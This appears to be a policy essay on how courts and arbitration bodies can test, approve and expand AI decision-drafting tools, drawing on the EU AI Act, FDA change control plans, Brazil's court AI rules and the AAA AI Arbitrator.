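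Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising single response is a greater government role in the market for AI justice. For a court, that could mean publishing instructions that state its position on contested legal questions instead of accepting the model's default. If a new version of the model departed from those instructions, the court could treat that as a defect and reject the version. Changing the position would require a public decision by someone with the authority to make it.

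## Testing and approving each new version

To reject a faulty version before it affects anyone, a court must test it first. Software companies and medical device makers already test updates before release, and a tribunal could adapt their methods. The example here is again the small-claims tribunal whose tool drafts decisions on unpaid invoices.

### A release procedure

When the supplier offers a new version, the tribunal first freezes the model, instructions, source documents and safety filters of the version in use until the test is over. If someone rewords the instructions halfway through, staff can't tell whether the new wording or the new model caused a difference in the results. New judgments are an exception because the tool has to follow current law. Staff can add them to both versions on the same day and note the date.

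Before anyone sees the test results, the tribunal writes down what the new version has to achieve. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced the update might find a reason to accept any score.

Staff then pick, say, 300 decided claims at random, remove the outcomes, and have the new version draft a decision for each. They count how many claims the new version gets right, and how many it gets wrong that the old version got right. These new errors lower the compatibility score. They can occur only where the two versions reach different results, so staff can start with those claims.

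Staff also sort the results by type of party and claim. If companies brought 240 of the claims and individuals 60, a new version might correct 12 errors in the companies' claims and add six in the individuals'. Total errors would fall by six, but the error rate for individuals would rise by ten percentage points. Which side the new errors favour also matters, because a version that slightly favours creditors could pass the accuracy test and still shift many close cases towards them.

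The next step is parallel running, in which the new version drafts decisions in live claims, but the drafts go into a separate file and have no effect. This can expose problems that tidy old files don't contain, such as unreadable scans or a new kind of chat export. A tribunal with 10,000 claims a year would receive 300 in about 11 days.

During parallel running, the reviewer decides each live claim after reading the old version's draft, so her decisions will tend to agree with that version even where it is wrong. For a fair comparison, someone who has seen neither draft has to decide a sample of the claims.

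If the new version passes, the tribunal tells its reviewers before the switch which kinds of claim the new version handles better or worse than the old one, and shows them a few examples of each.

The tribunal also keeps the old version available and decides in advance who can order a return to it and what would justify one, such as three wrong dates in a week. But returning to the old version doesn't correct decisions already made. If staff discover the fault after two weeks, they may have to review nearly 400 claims.

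To find those claims, they need a record of which version handled each claim, including the exact name of the model, the instructions and documents in use, and the time of each draft. The tribunal also needs a rule for claims already under way when the version changes. Finishing each claim on the version that started it is simplest for the parties, but the tribunal must then run two versions for a while.

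### What a clean test can establish

Even a test that finds no new errors leaves room for many. If the new version introduced errors in 1% of claims, the chance of seeing none in 300 random claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. For *n* claims without a new error, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

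| Claims tested, no new errors found | Upper limit on the rate | Possible new errors in 10,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

So a version that makes no new errors in the 300-claim test could still make up to about 100 a year, all in claims that the old version got right and the reviewer has learned to trust. If the test finds one new error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The limit is also much higher for small groups of claims. If only 30 of the 300 claims concern defective work and the test finds no new errors in them, the new version could still make new errors in nearly one in ten defective-work claims.

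This calculation assumes that the test claims are new to the tool and resemble future ones. A language model may have been trained on a published judgment, and can then repeat the outcome without working it out. If 200 of the 300 test claims were in the training data, only the other 100 are evidence about unseen claims, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%.

Courts can rarely check whether a model was trained on the claims used to test it, because most makers of large models don't publish a full list of their training data. They can instead test it on claims decided after the training ended, or on claims that nobody has published. Anyone who relies on the American Arbitration Association's test of its AI Arbitrator on completed cases would need to know that the association hadn't also trained the tool on those cases. A test also becomes less reliable if a supplier keeps adjusting the tool's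 instructions until it passes the same 300 claims, because the final score no longer predicts how the tool will do on others.

A change in the law can make a test misleading. Suppose an appeal court has reversed the rule on agreements made by text message, and 30 of the test claims depended on the old rule. A version that applies the new rule will appear to make 30 new errors, while a version that ignores it will appear to get those claims right. Before every test, somebody who knows the law has to re-mark or remove any claims affected by such a change.

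### How the EU AI Act treats updates

Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk tool must carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the tool meets the Act's standards. Article 43(2) lets makers of judicial tools do this without an outside body. They have to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, this duty applies even if the same court keeps using the modified tool.

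*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial under Article 3(23) if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk standards or changes the tool's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

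A supplier that adds admissibility recommendations to a drafting tool has probably changed the tool's purpose. If the court adds that function itself, it can become the "provider" and take on the maker's duties. Replacing the underlying language model is harder to classify. CERRE considers a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the model in a recruitment tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The classification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change, which gives suppliers a reason to describe future updates broadly.

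Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance, assessed them and put them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) adds a duty to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. A settlement predictor could create such a loop by forecasting that freelancers will recover only half their fees. More of them would then settle for half, and those settlements would seem to confirm the forecast when the predictor learned from them.

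The rules work less well when updates affect other tools or accumulate. CERRE describes a hospital where an update makes one system's risk scores more accurate but disrupts an unchanged alarm system that relies on them. In a court, a new timeline tool could similarly disrupt the tool that drafts decisions from its timelines, so the court would have to test the two together.

Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates introduces errors in 1% of the claims that the previous version got right, the final version could get wrong nearly 10% of the claims that the original got right. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic checks for such cumulative changes. It also wants routine changes to stay outside the regime so that makers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exclusion, are among the members that gave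 CERRE support or input for the series, although CERRE says that the views are the author's own.

CERRE also finds that the Act largely does not address how companies should tell one another about modifications. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system for approving updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without seeking approval again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

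The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan should contain. The first describes the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

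The plan has to keep the device within its intended use. It should also state how often updates are likely and whether they will install automatically. The FDA suggests limiting what automatic updates can change. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. Users should learn what has changed, for example through a version history. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan will usually need new permission, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

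Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung disease, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that its update had to meet the same targets as the original device for detecting the disease and for correctly identifying people without it. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The makers also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients. Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, more than half of them in radiology.

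A tribunal could borrow much of this. Its plan might allow the supplier to replace the model up to four times a year if each replacement meets fixed limits on new errors, and require separate approval for any new function. Parties could read the plan before they file, so they would know how the tool might change even if they didn't know which version they would get.

Parts of the FDA's system don't transfer to tribunals. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but when two good judges disagree about whether a builder took reasonable care, no later test will show who was right. The plan for such questions would need a panel of judges to compare drafts, and would have to allow for the panel splitting. The FDA's system also relies on the maker controlling the model, and a tribunal that rents a model can't promise how the maker will train the next version.

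Dispute resolution also has no equivalent of the FDA. A tribunal that writes its own plan, runs its own test and approves the result has an interest in passing a version that saves it money. An update to a medical tool can make every patient better off, but changing the result of a dispute always takes something from one of the parties. A tribunal therefore has to explain why the new result is more correct, and can't rely only on better average performance.

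### What courts and arbitration bodies require now

In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's binding *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) requires courts to check that an AI tool respects fundamental rights at every stage of its life, expressly including updates and retraining. The court that develops or buys a tool must rate its risk, preferably during testing and approval, and publish the rating before making the tool available on the judiciary's shared platform.

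High-risk tools need regular audits. Courts must also review low-risk tools periodically to check that technical changes haven't made them high-risk. A court must withdraw a tool if it finds a discriminatory bias that it can't remove. Each court must put people or a committee in charge of monitoring, and a national committee can change a tool's risk rating. When there are signs of a rights violation, the bar association and public prosecutors can see the impact assessments and ask the national committee to consider an audit. These provisions are much firmer than those of most courts, but they don't set the number of cases a test needs or a limit on new errors.

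Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk tools will have to monitor them, keep logs and report serious incidents. Akin Gump lists these among the duties that users of the AI Arbitrator should consider if the Act applies to them. A log is more useful if it records which version produced each output.

Elsewhere, most of what courts publish is advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) suggests ways for judges in England and Wales to minimise risks, but it does not set out a procedure for approving software. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts' *Due diligence survey* is an optional set of questions to help courts and vendors assess a tool before adoption.

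The American Arbitration Association's commitments are mostly statements of intent. It has an AI Governance Committee and, according to Akin Gump, promises ongoing monitoring of the AI Arbitrator. It also publishes release notes, but Akin Gump's account mentions no duty to tell parties about a new version during their case or to record which version prepared an award. The committee might require both, but parties can't hold it to an unpublished rule.

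Procurement contracts could make such intentions binding. Mondaq's *Procuring trust* advises public bodies in Britain to demand evidence that a supplier has tested a tool on the population it will serve, and to continue the checks after launch. Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* points government buyers to advice on avoiding dependence on one vendor and planning for the end of a product's life. VIDIZMO's *What courts should ask AI vendors* goes further by asking for named models, a version identifier on every output and a contractual duty to give notice of changes. VIDIZMO is itself a vendor, but these terms would serve a court well whoever supplied the tool.

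It is less clear how often buyers obtain such terms. After a March 2026 workshop with vendors and public buyers, the British trade association techUK reported that questions about liability and model drift (a gradual change in a tool's performance) were going unanswered every day in talks with vendors.

### The price of waiting

A tribunal that freezes a version of an AI tool keeps making that version's known mistakes. If a new version would reduce the rate of wrong decisions by two percentage points, a six-week test in a tribunal with 10,000 claims a year would leave about 23 people with wrong decisions that switching immediately would have avoided.

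The delay is easier to defend because known mistakes are simpler to manage than unknown ones. While the test runs, reviewers can keep checking the claims that the old version tends to get wrong, and the tribunal can send the worst kinds straight to a person. The tribunal can also test an urgent repair faster if it is narrow. Adding one missing statute to the tool's documents doesn't need the same test as a new model, though staff should still check some unrelated claims for side effects.

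Sometimes the model's maker withdraws a version, so the tribunal can't freeze it. A contract can require notice, which has to be long enough to test the replacement. Ninety days would probably be enough for the large tribunal. A tribunal with 500 claims a year would need more than seven months just to run 300 live claims in parallel. The smaller tribunal could rely more on decided claims in its test, host a model with published weights, or, if it still has people who can draft, have them draft until the replacement passes.

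A supplier might also change a rented model without telling anyone. To catch this, staff could run the same 50 old claims through the live tool every week. Answers can vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so staff would first have to measure the normal variation and then look for a larger shift.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer for small institutions. In the earlier example of an update, the old and new versions differed on 21% of claims, which would be 63 claims in a test of 300. If a qualified person reads each one for $150, the test costs $9,450. That is about 95 cents a claim for a tribunal with 10,000 claims a year, but about $19 a claim for one with 500. With four updates a year, the small tribunal would pay about $76 a claim, which could cancel out whatever the tool saved.

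Institutions with similar cases could share a test. Twenty tribunals with 500 claims each would pay about $470 apiece, the same cost per claim as the large tribunal. Together they could also collect the 3,000 test claims needed to bring the limit on new errors down to 0.1%, which would take any one of them at least six years alone. But they would need to protect confidential files with a safeguard like the one in Brazil's resolution, which makes anonymisation compulsory for confidential data that courts use to develop or train models.

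Brazil already has much of what courts need to share the testing of new versions. Its Sinapses platform lets courts store, test, distribute and audit models, and the National Council of Justice tells courts to give priority to developing tools together. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts' survey and its AI Sandbox, where judges can try out tools, could be a starting point for a similar system, but it would also need a way to test each release.

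Even with a shared test, each tribunal would need to test the model on a smaller set of its own claims. Tribunals may use different instructions, and a model that handles one region's invoices well may misapply another region's deadline. If all 20 tribunals relied only on the shared result, an error that the test missed would reach all of them at once.

Whoever runs the shared test gains influence over the law by deciding which answers count as right. *Continuities and disruptions in the National Council of Justice's strategy* finds that Brazil's council supervises all the algorithms that the country's courts develop and does not allow judging itself to be automated. Yet the technology can still appear as a way to put particular legal doctrines into effect. A shared testing body could limit its influence by publishing how it marks contested questions and leaving out those on which the courts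 still disagree. It could keep the test claims secret so that they don't end up in the next model's training data.

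## Changing the tool's role in stages

A release test can show that a new version makes fewer errors in the work a tool already does. The operator then has to decide whether the tool should handle more or less of a case. To keep the procedure predictable, the operator can publish the possible changes to the tool's role in advance, along with who may make them and what evidence they need.

### Pilots limited by type and value

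A pilot gives a tool a new role in a narrow set of cases, and whoever runs the procedure uses the results to decide whether to extend that role. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator this way in November 2025, for documents-only construction disputes. The association said this narrow start had allowed it to test the system's accuracy and oversight. After the pilot, it planned to add industries, case types and higher-value claims.

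A limit on claim value caps the harm from a tool's errors while people learn about the tool. If a tool gets 10% of 200 awards wrong and the average claim is $15,000, at most about $300,000 goes to the wrong side. With an average claim of $60,000, the same error rate raises that figure to $1.2 million. So a tool can be ready for small claims but not for larger ones, even if it is equally accurate on both.

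Extending a pilot in one direction at a time is safer. Larger construction claims have longer files, and commercial disputes involve different contracts and law. If an operator adds both at once and sees more errors, it won't know which change caused them.

A pilot can also have too few cases to support any conclusion. In February 2026 Akin Gump reported that the association planned to extend the tool to other industries and higher-value disputes that year, but as of March the tool had not produced an award.

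### The AI Arbitrator since its launch

The American Arbitration Association had promised this expansion before the tool was available. Its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (September 2025) said that more industries, dispute types and higher-value claims would follow in 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived at Least in Some Cases* (2025), the association wanted to "hear from the market" about which documents-only cases to add next. Asking the market is a good way to measure demand, but parties may well request a type of case that the tool handles badly.

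The advertised savings also predate the launch, so they can't have come from real awards. The American Arbitration Association's sheet *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (8 October 2025) already gave similar figures from "early testing".

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its next product, the non-binding Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to produce a simulated decision for one party. The user uploads both sides' arguments and evidence, and no human arbitrator takes part. The simulator covers commercial and construction disputes, but not international disputes or those between health insurers and care providers. In May, Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, expected a June release, but the association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, later listed August.

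A simulator is a low-risk way to try a tool in a new field, since its mistakes bind nobody. It could also supply evidence for giving the tool a binding role. If some users later took the same dispute to ordinary arbitration, the association could compare the simulated decision with the award. The association's description of the product doesn't mention such a comparison.

The simulator may also give one side an advantage. Lerner suggests that parties use it to rehearse their submissions. A contractor could rewrite its position statement until the simulator found in its favour, then file that version in a case where the AI Arbitrator drafts the award. The human arbitrator might never notice the disadvantage to an opponent who couldn't afford to rehearse. The association could reduce this disadvantage by giving both parties the same access to the simulator.

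The AI Arbitrator appears to have moved more slowly. In May Lerner still expected it to reach other dispute types later in the year, and the American Arbitration Association's website describes its benefits only for two-party, documents-only construction cases. The association doesn't appear to have published what results would justify extending the tool to other disputes. In February 2026 the association told a United Nations audience that it could "slow, intervene, or pause expansion", but its slides gave no threshold for a pause. In June the association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* said only that the future "may include more dispute types".

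In September the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched an AI ambassador programme for arbitrators and mediators. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the programme's four groups will study AI evidence and arbitration procedure, disputes about AI, automated commerce, and digital assets. None of these topics expressly covers the AI Arbitrator's performance or the conditions for extending its use.

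Days later, the American Arbitration Association published *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey done with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. Experience may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to use it. The survey didn't cover the parties whose money is at stake, and trust is poor evidence of accuracy.

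The association's president, Bridget McCormack, who had championed the tool, was due to step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. Her successor could speed up the expansion or halt it. With published criteria, the parties would have known what to expect from either choice.

### Setting the conditions in advance

Some suggested criteria come from outside the association. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thinks businesses with many similar disputes may run their own pilots and track the time taken, fees, quality of awards and later challenges. Time and fees are easy to measure. Challenges are a weak measure because courts rarely reconsider the merits of an award. Quality is the most important measure, but assessing it requires someone to decide a sample of the cases again.

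Suppose independent arbitrators redecide 100 closed cases each quarter without seeing the tool's draft or the award. The operator announces beforehand that it will raise the limit on claims if the arbitrators disagree with the award in five cases or fewer, and lower it if they disagree in 15 or more. Otherwise, it will leave the limit unchanged.

The gap between the two thresholds prevents chance from changing the rules too often. If the true rate of disagreement stayed at 10%, the operator would raise the limit by luck in about 6% of quarters and lower it in about 7%. Suppose the operator instead used a single threshold, raising the limit at ten disagreements or fewer and lowering it at 11 or more. At the same rate of disagreement, the limit would change every quarter, rising in 58% of quarters and falling in the other 42%.

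These thresholds mean little without a human baseline, because two competent arbitrators may disagree in 10% of cases or in 25%. An operator that aims for human parity should therefore include some awards written without the tool in the same sample, and set its thresholds after measuring how often people disagree about those awards.

Another difficulty is that if the supplier replaces the model four times a year, each version will leave service at about the time its first results arrive. The operator could require several versions in a row to meet the target before extending the tool's role. That would be evidence that the supplier and the release tests are reliable, though it wouldn't guarantee that the next version is as good.

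Lowering the limit will usually be harder than raising it, because it costs money and means admitting a mistake. An operator that has let experienced arbitrators go may not be able to do it. It therefore helps if the reduction takes effect automatically, and if someone outside the department that benefits from the savings counts the disagreements. One serious error, such as an award against a company that was never part of the dispute, should be enough to suspend the tool immediately rather than at the end of the quarter.

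### What consent can and cannot do

With an opt-in, the parties decide whether to use the tool in their case. For the AI Arbitrator, both sides make this choice after the dispute has begun, when they know what it is about. At a conference debate reported in the American Arbitration Association's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?*, panellists said that parties may accept more AI in return for lower costs, but only if they agree knowingly. To make an informed choice, a party needs to know how often arbitrators correct the tool's drafts as well as the advertised savings.

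Opt-in may also lead to very few cases. A customer who owes money and benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. The European Union's online dispute resolution platform, a public service for consumers' complaints, had this problem even though no AI made decisions. A trader had to agree before a dispute body could take the case. The European Commission found that only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body, and the EU closed the platform in July 2025.

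The cases that reach a voluntary pilot may be unusually easy. Suppose a tool gets 5% of simple disputes wrong and 20% of complicated ones. If nine in ten volunteers have simple disputes, the pilot's error rate will be 6.5%. If half of all disputes are complicated, the error rate will rise to 12.5% once the operator makes the procedure standard. A pilot's results should therefore list the cases in which one side refused, by type and value, so that readers can see which kinds of dispute the pilot missed.

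Consent is much weaker if a company obtains it through its standard terms. The Verge points out that nearly everyone has signed an arbitration clause in some terms of service. A customer who accepts the terms in January cannot judge how a tool will perform in a dispute that arises in November, because the operator may have updated it several times by then.

Companies may soon have a strong reason to write AI-led arbitration into such terms. In a mass arbitration, lawyers file hundreds or thousands of individual demands against one business, which must pay most of each filing fee. National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association received about 280,000 such demands in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025. At $2,000 a case, a business would pay $10 million for 5,000 demands before an arbitrator reads any of them.

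A cheaper procedure could also help customers if it gave them decisions on claims that nobody now hears. But the company would choose the procedure, and it gains the most from the lower price. One safeguard would be to count consent only if the customer gives it after the dispute has begun, and to make sure that refusing doesn't cost more. Similarly, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline says that arbitrators should refrain from using AI themselves if the parties disagree about it, Mondaq reports.

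### Rules that expire, and supervised exemptions

Under an expiry clause, the tool loses its role on a fixed date unless the legislature, court or institution that wrote the rule renews it. Ideally, that body bases its decision on results from the period that is ending. The clause usefully requires supporters of the tool to justify keeping it, rather than leaving critics to argue for its removal as they would under a permanent rule. It can fail if renewal becomes a formality. The rule should also say what happens to cases that are still open on the last day.

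A supervised exemption, often called a regulatory sandbox, lets selected providers do something the ordinary rules forbid while a regulator monitors them. The Utah Supreme Court set one up in August 2020. It let approved businesses offer legal services using forms of ownership or types of provider, including software, that the usual rules didn't allow. The businesses had to report data on their services and on complaints. The court reported very few complaints of harm compared with the number of services.

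That result is encouraging, but a client who received bad advice may never find out, so a low number of complaints has the same weakness as a low number of appeals. In 2021, before the planned two-year pilot had ended, the court extended it to seven years. The extension gave the court more data, but it also shows how easily a deadline can move. The Utah programme concerned who may give legal help, not who may decide a dispute, where a mistake also harms an opponent who never chose the provider.

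A legislature could adapt the idea to decisions by, for example, letting a tribunal use a tool to decide undisputed invoices under $2,000 for two years. People would have to redecide a random sample of 200, and the permission would end automatically if nobody published the results. A court or arbitration body often couldn't grant such an exemption alone, because legislation may reserve the decision for a person. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that California was a step closer to becoming the first state to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

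### A right to a person afterwards

The remaining safeguard is a right to have a person decide the case again. The dissatisfied party chooses whether to use it based on the decision and any reasons given for it. The EU's directive on consumer disputes will require such a right, while the AI Arbitrator relies on human review before the award.

Whether people use their right to appeal depends heavily on the cost. Suppose an appeal costs a $100 fee and six hours of work that the loser values at $20 an hour, or $220 in all. Someone who has wrongly lost $500 and sees a 40% chance of winning can expect to recover $200, so appealing isn't worthwhile. A company that has lost $5,000 and has the same chance can expect to recover $2,000, so it will appeal and may get the same kind of mistake corrected.

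Michigan had a much worse experience with unemployment benefits, a neighbouring field. From 2013 to 2015 the state used software to accuse claimants of fraud and impose penalties, often without a person checking the file. Claimants could appeal, but some never saw the notice because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93%. The appeals had not revealed the scale of the problem in time to protect those people.

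An operator can make the right easier to use by charging nothing, explaining it in plain language, and accepting a one-line request. It can also send some cases to a person without a request, starting with those where the losing party never replied. In January 2026 the American Arbitration Association changed its platform to show arbitrators what a silent party has and hasn't submitted. This works because an arbitrator reviews every case. In a procedure where the tool decides first, nobody would see this information unless the operator arranged for someone to check it.

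The person who hears the appeal should read the file before the tool's reasons. Mondaq warns that a first draft tends to shape the final text of an award, and reading the tool's reasons first could influence the reviewer in the same way.

### How fair people find a machine's decision

Even a correct decision can leave people feeling that nobody listened to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the 2022 study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia that Feiner describes, found that people rated a human judge's proceedings as fairer than an AI judge's. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and in some conditions people thought the AI proceedings were no less fair than the human ones.

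Somewhat surprisingly, people attributed the gap mainly to doubts about whether an AI judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. Doubts about whether the parties could speak, or whether the judge would understand them, mattered less. If that is right, published evidence of accuracy might increase a tool's legitimacy more than a friendlier interface would.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated, but not when it was only technically complicated. This somewhat supports starting AI tools on invoice disputes and keeping family disputes with people.

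Notice and human oversight can also narrow the gap, as they did in Martin and Waldman's experiment. But a signature on an unread draft might reassure people just as much as a careful review. An operator that judged its procedure only by people's ratings could therefore stop the careful reviews without its ratings falling.

All of these participants read about invented cases and had nothing at stake. A pilot could survey real parties instead, and it should report winners and losers separately, since people who have just lost tend to be less satisfied with any procedure. It could then compare people who lost cases decided by the tool with people who lost in ordinary arbitration.

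### Who would extend the tool's role, and who would hold it back

The strongest reason for extending the tool's role is that many people now can't afford to get a decision. On the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, McCormack wrote that at least one side has no lawyer in 75% of civil cases in US state courts, and that 92% of Americans can't afford one for their civil legal problems. She argued that the gap between human and AI decision-makers is narrowing, and looked forward to parties choosing an AI that hears both sides and gives a binding decision. The association now promises human review, so this would give the AI a much larger role.

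Her 92% should be treated with caution. It resembles a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. That finding doesn't measure the share of all Americans who can't pay. It still describes a large unmet need, and a cheap decision by a tool may be the only one available to someone who can't get enough legal help.

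The AI Arbitrator has so far done little for these people. A claimant pays $2,500, which would use up a $2,500 claim, and the tool began with building contracts, not rent deposits or unpaid wages. The association has also promised to include higher-value claims, which would take the tool further from the people in McCormack's argument. If the aim is access, it is more important to lower the fee and include smaller claims, and to test how the tool treats parties who write badly and file the wrong documents.

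People who oppose giving the tool a larger role point to work that case files don't record. Simple Justice's *Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025) is by a lawyer who estimates that he handled about 1,500 trials as a volunteer small-claims arbitrator in Manhattan. He often got the parties to settle, which spared them some of the hostility and the trouble of collecting an award, and he calls the work "far more art than science". Even if a tool matched all his awards, that would not cover the cases that settled.

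The panellists at the association's conference similarly accepted AI arbitrators for low-value, documents-only disputes when the parties opt in, but not for complex, high-stakes cases that involve hearings and judging who is telling the truth. Lerner reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts. The distinction is not always clear, because two written statements about the same conversation can contradict each other as sharply as two witnesses. An operator could send a documents-only case to a person, or to a hearing, once the outcome depends on which statement to believe.

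Using a claim's value to decide which disputes go to AI is more troubling. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of a two-tier system in which large disputes get extensive human deliberation and small ones go to AI. Supporters can fairly reply that two tiers already exist, since people with small claims often get no decision at all. That reply is convincing unless a court or company uses the tool to replace a hearing that people with small claims could previously get. A plan for extending the tool should therefore state whether it will replace such hearings or add to them.
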